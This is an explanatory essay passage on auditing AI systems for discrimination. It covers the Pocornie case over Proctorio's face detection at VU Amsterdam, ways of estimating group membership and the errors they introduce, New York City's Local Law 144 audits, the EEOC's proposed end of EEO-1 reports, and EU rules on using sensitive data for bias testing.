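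Pocornie complained to the university, which denied any discrimination. Proctorio told the university that an external investigation had found nothing wrong with the software. The university thought an unstable internet connection was a better explanation than her skin colour, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022). She then went to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which issues non-binding rulings on equal treatment.

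In December 2022 the Institute found that Pocornie had established a presumption of discrimination. She was the first to do so for an algorithm, according to the Institute's press release, which PONT Data&Privacy reposted as *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022). She had two pieces of evidence. Both sides agreed that the software had sometimes given her trouble, and academic research showed that face detection generally works less well on people with darker skin. Neither was a comparison of VU's own students. The Institute accepted the general research because she had no effective way to examine the software, and the EU's Court of Justice had allowed people in that position to rely on more general data.

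The university also had evidence, but the Institute found it inadequate. Outsiders could not read the investigation that Proctorio relied on. The university said its logs showed that Pocornie had not had an unusual number of problems, but the data were incomplete and did not allow a sufficient comparison with other students. The Institute gave the university ten weeks to produce better evidence.

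In October 2023, the Institute issued its final ruling that the software had not discriminated against Pocornie, after the university showed that she had no more trouble than other students. According to Erasmus Magazine, the Institute also accepted that the university, under pressure from the pandemic, had relied on Proctorio's information instead of testing the software first. The EEOC's 2023 guidance was stricter with employers that relied on a vendor's assurances.

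Pocornie did win on one point. The university had waited seven months to deal with her complaint, and the Institute attributed the delay to racial discrimination, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* (2023). The university apologised and promised to review its complaints procedures.

### What shifting the burden achieved

Under the EU's Race Equality Directive, once a person establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to prove that there was none. Title VII requires more at the start, because a worker must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. General research and one student's bad experience would almost certainly not be enough to show this. An American plaintiff can get the employer's data through the courts, but first has to find a lawyer and file a plausible claim.

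The shift did produce evidence. The university had dismissed Pocornie's complaint based on its supplier's assurances, and it made a proper comparison only after the Institute told it that it would lose without one.

But the comparison was only about Pocornie, and a disparate impact case has to compare groups. In VU Amsterdam's *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), the university says that no discrimination occurred "in this individual case". That qualification matters because software can disadvantage a group even when an individual complaint fails. Suppose 1,000 students, 100 of them with dark skin, take online exams, and the software repeatedly fails to detect 20% of the dark-skinned students and 5% of the others. If one of the 80 dark-skinned students without repeated failures complains about a single bad exam, the university can use the logs to clear itself, even though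 dark-skinned students are four times as likely as the others to have repeated failures. To discover this disparity, the university would have to sort its logs by skin colour, which it presumably never recorded.

Some seemingly innocent explanations for a disparity may be part of it. In its *Response to RTL Nieuws*, Proctorio accepts that face detection depends on lighting. If a dark-skinned student needs a brighter lamp than a light-skinned student in the same room, that need is part of the disparity. Pocornie made this complaint when she said that students shouldn't need "a lamp in their face" to take an exam.

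*Why we should believe Black women more than we believe tech companies*, an essay about the final ruling, accuses the Institute of taking the companies' word over the complainant's. That seems unfair to the first ruling, in which the Institute refused to accept an investigation it couldn't read. The criticism fits the final ruling better, because the deciding evidence came from the party she had accused.

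A tribunal could reduce this problem by telling the operator which comparison to make. To test face detection, the university could have sat volunteers with different skin tones in front of the same webcam and changed the lighting and the internet connection one at a time. Volunteers can describe their own skin tone, so the university would not have needed a record of every student's race.

### Substitutes for knowing someone's group

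For most overseers, auditors have no volunteers to provide demographic data. A platform has data on what its users post and roughly where they live, but seldom on their race and almost never on whether they have a disability. An auditor can try to get around the missing data in several ways.

The simplest way to learn which group people belong to is to ask them. Their answers are usually the best evidence of how they see themselves, but many people won't answer, and those who distrust the platform may be the least willing. A survey of current users also leaves out the people an auditor most needs to count, those whose accounts the filter has already closed. Disability is especially difficult to measure because people may hide a condition they think will count against them. A university's list of students with exam adjustments includes only those who asked for one.

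The categories can also change, as the EEOC (2026) recounts in a proposal to stop collecting workforce data. In 1966 it had employers classify workers by sight and discouraged them from asking. Since 2005 it has preferred that workers identify themselves. People with origins in the Indian subcontinent belonged to none of the minority groups on the first form, and the forms for state governments and schools in 1973 and 1974 counted them as white. Broad categories can also hide disparities, such as one between Korean and Indian workers if a form counts both as Asian.

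When auditors can't ask people their race, they can estimate it from names and addresses. US regulators have done this for car loans, because lenders generally aren't allowed to ask those borrowers about race. The usual method starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group, then adjusts it for where the person lives. If half the people with a surname are Black and half are white, and a Black American is three times as likely as a white one to live in a certain neighbourhood, someone with that surname who lives there has an estimated 75% chance of being Black. The method assumes that within each group, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated. It works badly for people who took the surname of a spouse from another group, and it can't be used to estimate disability or sexual orientation.

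Auditors can look for dialect in any written text, but many Black Americans don't post in African American English and some other people do. Sap and colleagues therefore also checked tweets by people who had described themselves as African American. Models trained on the biased labels marked those tweets as offensive more often too, so the problem was not confined to tweets that software had identified as dialect.

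Paired test inputs, such as two sentences that differ only in the word "gay" or "straight", require no personal data. They are good at finding double standards but can miss disparate impact completely. If a tester had sent Duke Power two applicants without high school diplomas who differed only in race, the company would have rejected both under its diploma requirement. The requirement had unequal effects because a smaller share of Black men than white men in North Carolina had diplomas, and a test that gives both applicants the same qualifications removes that difference. Using names to signal race is also imperfect, because a name may suggest social class too.

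Researchers can also test software on public collections of labelled photographs. In 2021 the news site Motherboard reported that a student researcher had found open-source face detection software in Proctorio's code and tested it on nearly 11,000 faces. The software missed more than half of the Black faces and about 40% of the white ones. The results allow a comparison between groups that Pocornie's own experience could not provide, but photographs from a research collection aren't the same as webcam images taken in students' bedrooms.

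### How wrong labels shrink a gap

Mistakes about who belongs to which group usually make a disparity look smaller, because each group's figures include some people from the other. Suppose a filter flags 1% of a platform's 90,000 white users and 3% of its 10,000 Black users. An auditor guesses each user's race with a method that is right for 90% of each group. If the method's errors are unrelated to who gets flagged, the auditor will find rates of about 1% and 2%, because half of the 18,000 users labeled Black are white.

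| | Users | Users flagged | Flag rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| White users | 90,000 | 900 | 1.0% |
| Black users | 10,000 | 300 | 3.0% |
| Users the auditor labels white | 82,000 | 840 | 1.0% |
| Users the auditor labels Black | 18,000 | 360 | 2.0% |

The method correctly labels 90% of Black users and 90% of white users, but half of the people it labels Black are white. With 10,000 Black users and 90,000 white users, it labels 9,000 people from each group as Black. The measured gap between Black and white users is therefore just under one percentage point, when the true gap is two.

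In general:

measured gap = true gap × (share of those labelled Black who are Black − share of those labelled white who are Black)

Here the shares are 50% and 1.2%, so the auditor sees 49% of the true gap. If the auditor can estimate the two shares, perhaps by asking a random sample of users, they can recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by 0.49. Dividing also roughly doubles the margin of error, so the audit needs many more people to keep the same statistical power.

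The formula works only if labelling mistakes are unrelated to the flags, which is often untrue when auditors infer race from dialect. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 Black users write in African American English and nobody else does, and a filter flags 6% of those who write in the dialect and 1% of everyone else. It flags 250 Black users, or 2.5%, and 1% of white users, so the true gap is 1.5 percentage points. An auditor who uses dialect to identify Black users will compare 6% with 1% and report a gap of five points. That figure is correct for people who write in the dialect, but it exaggerates the disparity for Black users as a whole.

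Estimating race from names and addresses can also exaggerate a disparity. In *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019), Jiahao Chen and co-authors explain how this happens when an auditor assigns people a race only if its estimated probability is high. The Black people this method identifies tend to live in mostly Black neighbourhoods. If those neighbourhoods are poorer and a lender turns down more poor applicants, the audit will pick out the Black applicants most likely to be refused. An auditor therefore can't assume that the true gap is at least as large as the measured one.

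### New York City's published ratios

A legislature can try to solve the data problem by making operators publish the figures. New York City did this for hiring software with Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The summary gives each group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If the tool produces scores, the auditor counts a score above the median as a selection.

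The law requires ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them, but not for age or disability. Auditors may not infer anyone's race or sex, so the ratios exclude candidates who don't state theirs, and the summary only has to include how many there were. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although that ratio would be useful evidence for rejected candidates who sue.

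Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and co-authors had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer without a report might use no such tool, or might have decided that a manager's involvement exempts its tool.

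Nearly all the ratios in the eighteen published reports were above 0.8. Most hiring tools may treat groups roughly equally, but an employer with a bad result has an obvious reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it and publish nothing, so these reports are poor evidence about employers that didn't publish.

The New York State Comptroller's office reported in December 2025 that the city department responsible for the law had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

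Waiting for complaints is a bad way to enforce a law about software that people can't see. Pocornie knew something was wrong because the program reported that it couldn't find her face. A candidate whom software ranks below the median gets only a rejection or no reply, and neither would show that something was wrong.

The law doesn't cover monitors that employers use to discipline staff, and its formula would work poorly for them because a ratio of pass rates stays close to 1 when flags are rare. A publication rule for overseers would have to require data on flags and errors, as the EU's Digital Services Act partly does for moderators, and let someone other than the operator decide which systems it covers.

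### The proposed end of federal workforce reports

Employers are the one large group of operators that routinely record race and sex, and in the United States they do so partly because of a federal rule. Since 1966, private companies with at least 100 employees have had to count their workers by sex, race and job category and send the totals to the EEOC each year on a form called the EEO-1. The data typically cover more than 50 million employees, according to *Federal civil rights agency votes to scrap 60-year-old workforce diversity reporting rule* (Savage and Olson, 2026).

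On 21 July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the EEO-1 and similar reports from unions, state and local governments and schools. The EEOC gives several reasons. A rule requiring employers to classify workers by race must meet the strictest constitutional test, and the agency doubts that collecting data from every large employer, including those nobody has accused of discrimination, can pass. It also thinks the figures tempt employers to correct imbalances by discriminating, much as Scalia feared. The EEO-1 costs the agency about $3.9 million a year. Employers spend about $273 million, according to an earlier EEOC estimate quoted in the CHRO Association's *EEOC Proposes to Eliminate EEO-1 Workforce Demographic Reports*.

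A group of former Democratic commissioners and legal counsel replied that there is little evidence that companies routinely use the data for quotas or race-based hiring. Another group of former officials, quoted in Bricker's *EEOC Votes To Rescind Data Reporting Requirements* (2026), said employers would lose information about their industries that can warn them of discrimination in their own workplaces.

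The reports would not prove a case against an AI overseer, because they count workers and contain nothing about who was flagged, scored or dismissed. *Wards Cove* also established that an unbalanced workforce isn't enough to prove disparate impact. The reports are useful because of the records kept for them. A call centre that already knows each employee's race can compare clarity scores between groups in an afternoon, and a court can order it to do so. The proposal would also end the duty to make and keep the records connected with the reports.

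Many employers will probably keep the data regardless. Title VII still requires them to preserve records that could matter in an investigation, and a lawyer quoted by Savage and Olson was advising clients to "stay the course" because the figures help them defend against lawsuits. California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New York City have their own reporting rules. The EEOC still intends to demand such data when it investigates a particular employer.

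The agency's best answer to its critics is that an investigator with a complaint can ask for exactly the records that matter. But this depends on someone complaining, and the workers whom a monitor marks down may not know that it treats their group differently. Becker's *Does Your Employer Discriminate?* describes how investigators have used the reports to spot patterns that affect many workers at once.

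The comment period closed on 24 August. Becker reported on 10 September that the EEOC could finalize the rule by the end of the month with few changes, but there was no sign of a final rule by early December. The agency's chair had indicated that companies still had to file for the current cycle.

### European rules on sensitive data

European operators have the opposite difficulty, because the law restricts what they may collect. The General Data Protection Regulation bans the use of data that reveal someone's racial or ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The ban doesn't cover sex or age. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that it does cover information that reveals a sensitive trait indirectly, so an auditor who estimates ethnicity from surnames probably needs an exception as well.

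The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, added a narrow permission for companies that develop "high-risk" AI systems to use sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict who can see the sensitive data, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

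In its 2024 form, the EU AI Act gave permission to use sensitive personal data for bias testing only to developers of high-risk systems. The high-risk list includes software that watches for cheating in exams and software that monitors workers, but not ordinary content moderators. Proctorio could have relied on the permission to test face detection on people of known ethnicity, but VU Amsterdam, which used the software, could not have relied on it to sort its exam logs by ethnicity. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to organisations that use AI and to systems outside the high-risk list, which would include platforms and their filters.

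One condition of the 2024 permission is that a developer that collects sensitive data may not pass them to anyone else. This protects the people in the dataset, but it also stops an independent auditor from checking the developer's results against the original records. An auditor can still recruit volunteers who give explicit consent and test the software on them. A published test of this kind would help a student with a complaint like Pocornie's far more than general research on face detection, because it would concern the software that was used on her.
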